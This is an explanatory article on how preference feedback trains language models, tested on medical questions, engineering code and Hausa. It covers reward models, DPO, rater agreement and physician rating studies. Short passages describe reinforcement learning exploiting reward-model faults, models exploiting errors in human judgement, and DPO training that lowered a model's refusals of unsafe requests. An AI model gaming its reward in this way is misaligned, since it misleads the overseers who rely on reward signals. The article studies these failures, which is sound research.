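# Preference feedback for aligning language models in medicine, engineering and low-resource languages

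## How preference feedback trains a language model

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and computing again. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Preference feedback is one of the main methods for making such a model answer people usefully. A person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes the language model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones.

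According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two research groups independently proposed in 2011 that a program could infer its objective from comparisons of behaviour when nobody could write a good scoring rule for the task. The idea became widely known only with the release of ChatGPT. By then, developers had worked out the standard training procedure on everyday requests, nearly all of them in English. They had barely tested it on the work of doctors or engineers, or in languages with little text online, and what might go wrong there depends on what each step of the procedure does.

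### From example answers to a score

InstructGPT is the usual point of reference. It is a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability the model assigns to each successive token in the example answer.

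The contractors next ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs per prompt. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred (the chosen answer) and the other as rejected. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of more written examples, which is that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. This is a sensible assumption for emails and poems, but it is less obviously true of answers about drug interactions.

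People cannot score every answer that the last stage of training generates, so the researchers trained a substitute. A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give an answer a numerical score. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

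Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if the gap is 2. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits people's choices. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the chosen answer. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point above the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 point below.

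The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing and a score has no absolute meaning. If both answers are dangerous, the rater still picks one, and the comparison does not record that neither should have reached a patient. The score also combines accuracy, tone, length and caution into a single number, in whatever proportions the raters' choices imply.

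In the last stage, the model writes new answers (InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. If this training goes far enough, it exploits faults in the reward model and produces text that scores well but reads badly. The standard remedy is to penalise drift away from the fine-tuned model, so that training maximises the reward minus β times the drift. Drift is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets how strongly drift is penalised. The penalty keeps the model close to text that the reward model scores accurately, but it cannot help if the raters misjudged that text. Kaufmann and colleagues raise a related concern that a model may learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

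Preference feedback still worked well. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

Developers now treat preference training as one part of a longer process. Lambert separates it, as training that largely concerns style and hard-to-quantify taste, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. Rewards can also come from a rubric, a list of weighted, checkable criteria for an answer to a given prompt.

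### Training on pairs directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that direct preference optimization (DPO) can train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The derivation starts from the same objective, reward minus β times drift. For any given reward, one can solve for the model that maximises it. That model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn this equation round and the reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of a ratio (the trained model's probability for the answer over the starting model's), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss made entirely of probabilities that the two models already compute:

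$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

In this formula, x is the prompt, y_c is the chosen answer and y_r is the rejected one. Here π is the model being trained, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the same as in Bradley-Terry.

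At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and training raises the chosen answer's log-ratio to 2 and lowers the rejected answer's to −3. The chosen answer is now about seven times as probable as before, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. The margin inside σ is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss falls to about 0.47.

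Suppose instead that training had produced −5 and −10. The margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 10) = 0.5, and the loss is again 0.47, but the chosen answer is now about 150 times less probable than before training. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making the answer that the raters preferred less probable.

In practice, preference training can make the preferred answer less likely, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the model Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell on average from 0.99 to a low of 0.03. The lost probability can shift to answers that appear in neither half of the pair. Training other models to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In a larger experiment, they used DPO to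 train a model to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Razin and colleagues traced the effect to pairs whose two answers produce similar internal representations in the model, and they prevented the loss of refusals by filtering out the worst of these pairs. The same problem could affect expert corrections, since a clinician may change one dose and leave the rest of the answer alone. This is uncertain because the researchers measured similarity between representations rather than wording, and simpler measures based on tokens failed to identify the harmful pairs.

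Lambert writes that the practical effect of displacement is not well known. It does no harm if the probability moves to a paraphrase of the chosen answer, but in a language the model writes poorly, the probability could move to worse-written answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) still starts from DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers towards zero.

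DPO is cheap and simple to run, which matters a lot to a hospital research group or a small language community. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning performs slightly better than DPO in controlled comparisons, but that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

### Other algorithms and other judges

Preference pairs are scarce outside paid annotation projects. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable. A thumbs-up button can supply this data. In the paper's tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, the method performed as well as or better than DPO.

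*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Because it compares answers with this average, it does not need the second large model that earlier algorithms trained to estimate the expected score. GRPO normalises each score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the normalised rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four score 0, the group gives no direction for improvement because no answer scores above the average.

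AI feedback means preference labels from a model instead of a person. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first project to train an assistant this way, a model judged harmlessness and people judged helpfulness. Lambert notes that a strong model now chooses the preferred responses in most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods.

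An automated judge is any model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. The term covers both reward models and ordinary language models prompted to choose between two answers. Such judges are fast and cheap, but Lambert mentions a known bias towards long answers and another towards text that resembles the judge's own output.

### How often raters agree

Inter-rater agreement, how often two raters give the same label, is one check on labels from any source. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but a raw percentage like this makes raters look more consistent than they are, because two people who chose labels by coin toss would agree half the time.

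Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by dividing the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two raters agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is again assumed to be 50%, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would give a kappa of about 0.45.

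The correction for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare, as "unsafe" usually is. Two raters who each call 90% of answers safe, at random, will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). If real raters also call 90% of answers safe and agree on 85% of them overall, their kappa is only 0.17.

Even a high kappa shows only that raters are consistent. Suppose that 70% of raters pick the better of two answers and the rest err at random. A reward model fitted to their choices will score the better answer about 0.85 points higher, a modest gap. If 70% of raters instead share a misconception and pick the worse answer, the model will score that answer higher by the same amount, and collecting more labels from the same people will only make the wrong result more certain.

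### A child's fever, in Hausa

A low-resource language has little digital text and few annotated datasets, regardless of how many people speak it. Hausa is low-resource even though it has tens of millions of speakers, most of them in Nigeria and Niger, where much official and professional writing is in English or French. Finnish has about five million speakers but far more text for a model to learn from. The shortage also depends on the task, since a language can have plenty of news articles but no preference pairs about medicine.

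Suppose a parent in Kano, Nigeria, writes to a chatbot in Hausa that their child has had a fever since last night, and asks what to do. The model produces two answers. The first is long and kind. It explains that most fevers pass and recommends fluids, rest and paracetamol. The second is short. It asks the child's age and whether the child is drinking, advises a malaria test the same day, and warns that a baby under three months with a fever needs a doctor at once.

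The pipeline depends on raters being able to tell which of these answers is better. A general rater may well choose the long one because it looks more complete and considerate, and no later step will correct the mistake. The rater's instructions matter too. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because that required too much speculation about how people would use it. Judging advice about a feverish child consists mostly of that kind of speculation.

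A second assumption is that raters judge answers using only the information the model was given. A nurse who has the child's record open might see an age of six weeks and rewrite the answer to say that a six-week-old with a fever must go to hospital now. The correction is right for this child, but the parent never mentioned an age. Training on the correction therefore rewards the model for stating an age it was not given, when it should be rewarded for asking the child's age. InstructGPT's labellers had the opposite problem, because they had not written most of the prompts and had to guess from the text alone what the user had wanted.

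Both the judge and the model also need to know the language well. The Hausa word for fever, *zazzabi*, is also the first word of the name for malaria, *zazzabin cizon sauro*, literally the fever of a mosquito's bite. A judge with weak Hausa may not recognize which of the two an answer means and may judge it by its length or layout instead. Translating both answers into English for the judge can hide clumsy Hausa, because a translation program may turn it into tidy English. If the model writes poor Hausa, both answers may be hard for the parent to follow, and choosing the better one does not give the model the words that both lacked.

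Some ability carries over between languages. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, even though more than 96% of its data was English. But that is not reliable enough for advice about a sick baby, and getting the medicine right is harder than following an instruction. The best judge of the two fever answers would be a clinician who reads Hausa well and sees only what the parent typed. Such clinicians are rare and their time is expensive, so projects make do with a clinician who works in English, a Hausa speaker with no medical training, or an automated judge.

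## General classifications of feedback, tested on specialist work

An English-speaking clinician, a Hausa speaker with no medical training and an automated judge might all prefer the same answer about the feverish child. Their labels would look identical in a training set, even though they were based on quite different knowledge. Researchers have proposed several general classifications of feedback, most of them meant for any task. Specialist work is a hard test for these classifications because it matters a lot there who objected, to what, and with what information.

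### Form, purpose and content

*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) defines feedback as a function that takes a prompt and one or more answers and returns a judgement. It classifies feedback along four axes. The first is format, such as a score, a ranking, a written comment, separate scores for several qualities, or an edited version of the answer. The second is the objective, which is usually to make answers more helpful or less harmful. The third is when developers apply the feedback, which can be while they train a model or while it generates an answer. The fourth is whether they use people's judgements directly or train a substitute, such as a reward model.

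In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a feedback format from professional translation, a translator marks each faulty stretch of text and records the type and severity of the error. Fernandes and colleagues give the example of a Portuguese sentence praising Portuguese food as the best in the world, mistranslated as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." Here "worst" is a major accuracy error and "are" is a minor fluency error. A single score for the sentence, such as 0.7, would not show that the two errors differ in type and severity.

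Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Let Me Teach You*, took their categories from research on teaching. Their framework is called FELT, for feedback, errors, learner and task, and the learner is the language model. They sort the content of feedback into four areas:

- learner status: what the answer got right or wrong
- goal: the correct answer or an example solution
- procedural: instructions for the next attempt
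- peripheral: background, such as an explanation of a concept

Ten further dimensions describe the form of this content. Borges and colleagues write that the same types of feedback apply to coding, mathematics and storytelling. They acknowledge that little has been tested, and only conjecture that all ten dimensions affect how a model responds. Because the research they drew on was in English, they caution that the same feedback might affect a model differently in another language.

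### Three corrections

Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a patient with type 2 diabetes can start metformin, a common diabetes drug. The model says yes and gives the usual starting dose. The doctor then opens the patient's record and finds a blood test, not mentioned in the prompt, that shows very poor kidney function. The estimated filtration rate is 24, and doctors avoid metformin below 30. The doctor rewrites the answer to say that the patient must not take the drug because the rate is 24.

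An engineer asks for a program that shuts off a pump when a tank is nearly full. The compiler, which translates the code into a form the pump's controller can run, rejects line 14 because that line stores a decimal number in a variable declared to hold a whole number.

Finally, a Hausa speaker with no medical training reads an answer about a child's fever. The advice is sound, but one sentence follows English phrasing so closely that it reads like a bad translation. The speaker rewrites the sentence without changing its meaning. FELT's ten dimensions would describe the three corrections roughly as follows.

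| Dimension | What it records | Doctor | Compiler | Hausa speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Level of detail at which the feedback addresses the answer | Whole answer | One line | One sentence |
| Applicability of instructions | Whether there are instructions the model can apply | Yes, for this patient | None | None |
| Answer coverage | How much of the answer the feedback reflects | All of it | One line | One sentence |
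| Target coverage | How much of the desired performance it considers | The treatment decision | Valid code | Natural wording |
| Criteria | Which qualities it judges | Medical correctness | Rules of the programming language | Fluency |
| Information novelty | How much of it the model lacked | The test result | Little, since the rules are public | Possibly the phrasing |
| Purpose | Better performance or a clearer task | Performance | Performance | Performance |
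| Style | Plain or technical language | Technical | Technical | Plain |
| Valence | Positive or negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Mode | Text alone or other media too | Text | Text | Text |

These classifications capture the difference between content and language well. FELT records it under criteria, and a translator using MQM would mark the Hausa sentence as a minor fluency error. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) makes a similar division for passages that a rater likes, separating "craft and style" from what the passage contributes, such as a fact or a caveat. But the distinction is easily lost if a developer turns the Hausa edit into a preference pair, because nothing in the pair shows that the speaker objected to one sentence and had no view on the medicine.

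It is harder to classify feedback by whether the model could have known better. Information novelty comes closest to capturing this, but it treats the doctor's test result and the Hausa phrasing much the same, since both may be new to the model. The phrasing is worth learning because it will also suit the next user, whereas the filtration rate, like the baby's age in the nurse's correction, applies to only one patient. The correction should be judged by whether it is a grounded edit, meaning one that the information given to the model can support. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formalises a correction as a choice among all possible behaviours, which doesn't account for this limit either.

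Newer classifications fill some of these gaps. In the text-span study, raters also identify whether the information in a passage came from a retrieved document, the user's own question, or the model itself. A developer could usefully ask the same about the rater's correction. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts users' replies to a chatbot into five types: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with a correction, pointing out an error without one, asking for clarification, and praise. A model then judged whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, a user who requests a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan has expressed a personal wish. The model judged 47.9% of this feedback to be general, and a human annotator who reviewed 165 of its verdicts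 marked 86.1% as correct.

Such a filter would probably remove the doctor's correction. Removing the number would be right, but the filter would also discard the general lesson, which is to ask about kidney function before recommending metformin.

The largest gap in these classifications is the rater's competence on the case at hand. Fernandes and colleagues concede that a single feedback function may not capture the preferences of people who disagree. Borges and colleagues treat the source of feedback as part of its content, because a language model can identify the source only if the text includes it. That makes sense for the model, but the developer has to decide whether to train on the feedback at all, and that decision depends partly on who gave it.

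Of the general classifications, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) goes furthest in accounting for specialist work. Based on a survey of 141 papers, it classifies feedback along nine dimensions, including its intent, its level of detail and whether the person volunteered it. It also proposes seven quality criteria, and under these it discusses the knowledge a task demands and how far feedback depends on what the rater knows. The classification includes "meta-level" feedback, such as answers to questions about the rater's skill, which a reward model could take into account. However, a general skill rating would not reveal gaps in specific skills, such as an excellent paediatrician's inability to read Hausa.

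Metz and colleagues also separate tasks with an objective check from tasks without one, and the pump program belongs to both groups. The compiler always checks number types consistently, but it would also accept a program with the comparison reversed, which runs the pump when the tank is full. A developer needs to record which property the check covers.

Some projects have made categories for a single field, such as a taxonomy of clinicians' edits and the clinical dimensions of ClinAlign, a medical training experiment. One Hausa project dropped some of the harm categories it started with.

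### Teachers who are reliable only on some topics

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, turned competence on a particular case into a number. They start from the Bradley-Terry formula and multiply the gap between the two scores by a reliability β. Its value depends both on the teacher (their word for a rater) and on the pair under comparison:

$$P_k(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_k(A,B)\,(r_A-r_B)}}$$

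Here k is the teacher, and β is unrelated to the β that penalises drift. If the better answer scores 2 points higher, a teacher with a β of 1 picks it 88% of the time, and a teacher with a β of 0.1 picks it 55% of the time. The paediatrician might have a β of 1 for two English answers about fever and 0.1 for two Hausa answers that differ only in wording.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four programs acted as teachers, each most reliable in its own region of the task. When the training algorithm picked teachers at random, the average final reward was 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. When it always asked the teacher with the highest β for that pair, the averages rose to 756 and 890. The improvement is clear for walking but weaker for balancing, because there were only five runs and the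 standard deviation was above 330 in both conditions.

They also looked at pairs that fall between specialities, where every teacher's β is low. For example, two answers about fever could differ in both the dose and the quality of the Hausa, so that neither the clinician nor the Hausa speaker can judge both differences. One remedy is to compare only similar items. In the experiment, this raised the walking reward from 890 to 950 but lowered the balancing reward from 756 to 580, possibly because comparing very similar items gives little information.

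These are still toy experiments with no language in them, and the algorithm was given each teacher's β, which nobody can look up for a real doctor on a given question.

Several later papers address which teacher to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett and colleagues, 2023) picks the most informative teacher at each step. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also attaches a cost to each teacher and lets the program decide when a question is worth asking, which would suit projects that pay for clinicians' time. But it gives each teacher one reliability for every topic, which does not fit the paediatrician who reads no Hausa. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) again lets reliability vary with the context, and selects conversations and teachers together. The method in *Expertise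 Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) learns which expert to follow in which kind of case, but it needs the results of past decisions, and a chatbot's developer seldom finds out what happened to the patient.

Without such results, an algorithm has to infer reliability from the labels. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) does this while training the language model. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess, in proportions learned for each annotator. On three datasets with real crowd labels, the method beat the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 points of accuracy. The test favoured it somewhat, because the researchers had built the training pools from the most and least accurate annotators. Another version learns a separate reliability for each annotator on each task, which the paediatrician's case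 requires, but it was tested only with simulated annotators. All the tests used fixed labels such as "toxic" or "neutral", not preferences between written answers.

When two groups of raters disagree, comparisons alone also cannot show which group is right, however many are collected. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, allow a rater's reliability to be negative, so that the algorithm can reverse the labels of a rater who is consistently wrong and learn from them. But the formula predicts the same choices if the signs of all the scores and all the reliabilities are reversed. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. When this held in their synthetic tests, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time.

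Developers have reason not to count on the method in specialist work, because experts are often the minority of raters. If most raters share a misconception about fever and two clinicians do not, the method could mark the clinicians as adversaries and reverse their labels. A few pairs with a known right answer would settle whose labels to reverse. Hosseini and colleagues describe earlier work by Czempin and colleagues that learned how expertise varies with context and chose among versions of the model using a set of trusted labels, which someone competent still has to supply.

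### Describing feedback and using it

For the most part, general categories can describe specialist feedback, provided the developer also records what the rater knew that the model did not, and which parts of the answer the rater was competent to judge. There is much less support for the claim that a trainer can tell from these categories how to use the feedback.

The three corrections need different handling. For the metformin question, the developer could add the test result to the prompt and keep the doctor's answer, or leave the prompt alone and write a preferred answer that asks about kidney function. The compiler's result can serve as a reward for valid code, but something else has to check the pump. The developer can use the Hausa edit to teach phrasing, perhaps best through supervised fine-tuning, given the risk of likelihood displacement. A developer could not infer any of this from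 knowing that the doctor and the Hausa speaker both gave a negative comment in the form of an edit.

Preserving everything the rater wrote is not enough either. Some methods train a model on the prompt, the critique and the revised answer together, which loses the least information. But *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the model may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong.

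Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide some of the few measurements of how much feedback helps. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard prompts, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. One kind of error was a missing crucial detail, such as the condition that limits a database deletion to inactive accounts. Two models then revised the answers with and without feedback on the error. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller model and from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger one. The feedback was unrealistically good because the program that planted each error also wrote the comment on it.

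The researchers then took the cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the error and the one made without it did not, and had an automated judge compare the two. On planted errors, the judge preferred the fixed answer 80.9% of the time for the smaller model but only 54.6% of the time for the larger one, with ties counted as failures. In real conversations the figures were 54% and 34%, but these are less reliable because the automated measure of whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with human annotation (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for planted errors). Even on planted errors, using this judge to filter the larger model's revisions would have discarded nearly half of the fixes that depended on feedback.

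## Rating studies: clinicians, ordinary users and automated judges

A judge that discards corrections does harm only if the corrections were right. Rating studies test the assumption that a clinician would know whether they were. Several people or models judge the same answers, and researchers count how often they agree. The results can show whether one group of raters could replace another, but not which group is right when they differ or how a model trained on their labels would behave.

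Developers would like to replace clinician raters with ordinary users, who are plentiful, or with automated judges, which are cheap. Clinicians agree with each other less than one might expect, and their level of agreement heavily affects how good a replacement looks.

### Physicians judge the users' comparisons again

Much public preference data comes from websites where anyone can vote. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks one. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) pooled 103,575 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and another public collection, and used GPT-5.1 to find the 7,034 about medicine. Three physicians then independently judged each of these again.

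All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, for a kappa of 0.47. Their labels matched the original users' labels 60% to 64% of the time, which Lyu and colleagues take as a sign that clinical and lay preferences differ systematically.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because kappa corrects for chance and a match rate apparently doesn't (the paper never defines a match). But we can calculate the raw agreement between physicians. All three pairs of physicians agree in the 55.2% of comparisons where the three are unanimous, and one pair in three agrees in the 44.8% where they split two to one. The average is 0.552 + 0.448/3, or about 70%. A physician agreed with a user on about 62% of the comparisons, only about 8 points less than with another physician.

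Even that gap is uncertain. With two options, 70% agreement gives a kappa of at most 0.40, so the reported 0.47 suggests that the physicians could also call a tie. If so, some of the mismatches with users may be between "A is better" and "no difference". Some of the physicians' disagreement may also come from haste. They spent 632 hours labelling the pairs and revising a rubric for each one, which is under five and a half minutes per pair for three labels and at least two readings of the rubric.

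### What mismatched labels do to a score

Suppose clinicians prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.9. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on their choices learns a score gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Now suppose the developer has only users' labels, and these are the clinicians' labels with 38% flipped at random, for a match rate of 62%. Users then prefer A with probability 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.596, and the learned gap falls to ln(0.596/0.404), or 0.39.

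The users' labels still put A and B in the right order, but they give a much weaker training signal. With the drift penalty β set to 1, ideal training would multiply the probability of A relative to B by nine using the clinicians' labels and by about 1.5 using the users' labels.

A flip rate of 38% somewhat overstates the users' errors, because it also includes the physicians' inconsistency. If everyone errs independently around one shared clinical view, 70% agreement between physicians implies that each departs from that view 18% of the time, and a 62% match between users and physicians implies that users depart from it 31% of the time. Flipping 31% of the labels leaves a gap of 0.63. At either rate, random errors mainly add to the cost of labelling, because a developer can collect more labels until the errors average out.

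Real differences are unlikely to be random. Users who cannot check a dose have to judge by what they can see, such as length, tone or whether the answer offers a treatment, so they will make the same mistake on the same kind of pair. An overall match of 62% could consist of a 72% match on four-fifths of the pairs and a 22% match on the remaining fifth. That fifth might be the pairs where the better answer is a short instruction to go to hospital. On those pairs, A would win only 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.78 = 27.6% of the comparisons, and the reward model would score the worse answer almost a full point higher. Collecting more labels would not correct this, because the users share the mistake.

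A single match rate cannot distinguish these two situations. Lyu and colleagues avoided the question by replacing the users' labels with the physicians' majority vote, but a developer who cannot pay physicians needs to know where users' labels are wrong.

### What patients like and what doctors like

In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), a small study with both patients and doctors, experts gave physician-written answers 5 out of 5 for accuracy, style and precision. Patients' ratings of the same answers averaged 2.5 for trust, 2.1 for comprehension and 2.3 for emotional tone. The two groups scored different qualities, and the experts' marks did not vary, which suggests that they treated the physicians' text as the reference. The result shows that a correct answer can still serve patients poorly, but not that patients would choose an incorrect one.

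In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete were harder for the laypeople to understand. But with Gemini, laypeople had more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate. Whether accuracy and lay appeal conflict may depend on how a particular model writes.

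*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) studied people in urban India. The participants expected a request for medical advice to end in treatment, so they found a chatbot less useful when it refused to prescribe medication. They also took concise, directive language as a sign of competence and found a chatbot less credible when it offered options. A reward model trained on such preferences could learn to reward prescribing. Correcting it for a bias towards long answers would not help, because these users liked short ones.

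Restricting the vote to clinicians solves only part of this problem. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a version of Chatbot Arena for clinicians, who ask their own questions and choose between answers from two unnamed models. By November 2025 it had 1,571 votes from 357 users. Voters can also answer "tie" or "neither", options that a preference pair lacks. One voter explained that both models had misread a microscope image, and that one had mistaken brain tissue for liver.

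Clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on a vote, whereas Wu and colleagues say that visitors to the general arena typically spend a few seconds. Only 153 votes came with a reason. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail and about a fifth concerned accuracy, perhaps because both answers were usually accurate. Winning answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for losing answers. Once the researchers accounted for which models were competing and for other features of style, length no longer predicted the result, but bold text still did. Adjusting for style barely changed the overall ranking of the models.

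Wu and colleagues warn that a persuasive wrong answer could win too many votes. The design makes this more likely, because people often ask questions they can't answer themselves. A doctor asking about an unfamiliar drug is closer to an ordinary user than to an expert on that question. In other studies, clinicians review answers to real questions without knowing which system wrote them. In *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, 12 clinicians reviewed answers to 100 questions that physicians had asked a language model at work. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions from physicians in 30 specialties for a similar blinded evaluation.

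### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores each answer against a rubric instead of having raters choose between two answers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations and had contributions from 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and weighted each one from −10 to +10 points. GPT-4.1 then judges which criteria a model's answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

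For the parent whose child has a fever, a rubric might give 10 points for saying that a baby under three months needs a doctor at once, 6 for asking the child's age and 4 for plain wording, and subtract 8 for recommending leftover antibiotics. An answer that gives the warning in plain words but doesn't ask the child's age earns 14 of 20 points, a score of 0.70. If it also recommends the antibiotics, the score drops to 0.30. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports 48,000 criteria in total, nearly ten per conversation.

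Rubric scoring has an advantage over preference pairs because it can give two dangerous answers low scores. But the scores still depend on what the rubric's writers chose to reward. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), who built a rival medical benchmark, argue that HealthBench's rubrics favour exhaustive, risk-averse answers. Such answers suit a chatbot that advises patients unsupervised better than they suit an assistant to a busy doctor.

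To check whether GPT-4.1 applied the criteria as a physician would, OpenAI also had physicians mark a large set of answers against 34 shared criteria, recording only "met" or "not met". Most answers received marks from more than one physician, so the data also shows how much physicians agree with each other.

### Where physicians disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks, made by 186 physicians. The marks cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one answer. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

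Much of this agreement could be due to chance. Since 77% of the marks were "met", two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas then split the variance in the marks by source. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% and the criterion for 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained. The first figure means that few physicians were consistently lenient or harsh. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. These results don't prove that all the physicians were equally good, because one who marked at random but said "met" as often as everyone else would not stand out.

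Disagreement between physicians makes up only part of the unexplained 81.8% of the variance. The analysis has no separate term for the case, so the unexplained part also includes differences between cases that the physicians agree on, such as one answer meeting a criterion and another failing it. Two marks on the same case differ about 22% of the time, which accounts for about 60% of the total variance. By this rough estimate, about a quarter of the unexplained variance is not disagreement.

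The remaining disagreement is still large and hard to predict. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of disagreement, so rewriting the most contentious criteria would not help much. No two medical specialties differed significantly. Features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion predicted disputes only slightly better than chance.

Marks were disputed more often when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but hardly more often when the medical question itself was open. A separate group of physicians had already classified the uncertainty in 8,526 cases. The marks were in dispute in 13.2% of cases where these physicians saw no uncertainty, 13.4% where the medical question was open, and 28.0% where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous. Compared with cases without uncertainty, the odds of a dispute were 2.55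 times as high for missing context or ambiguous wording (0.28/0.72 against 0.132/0.868) and 1.01 times as high for real medical ambiguity.

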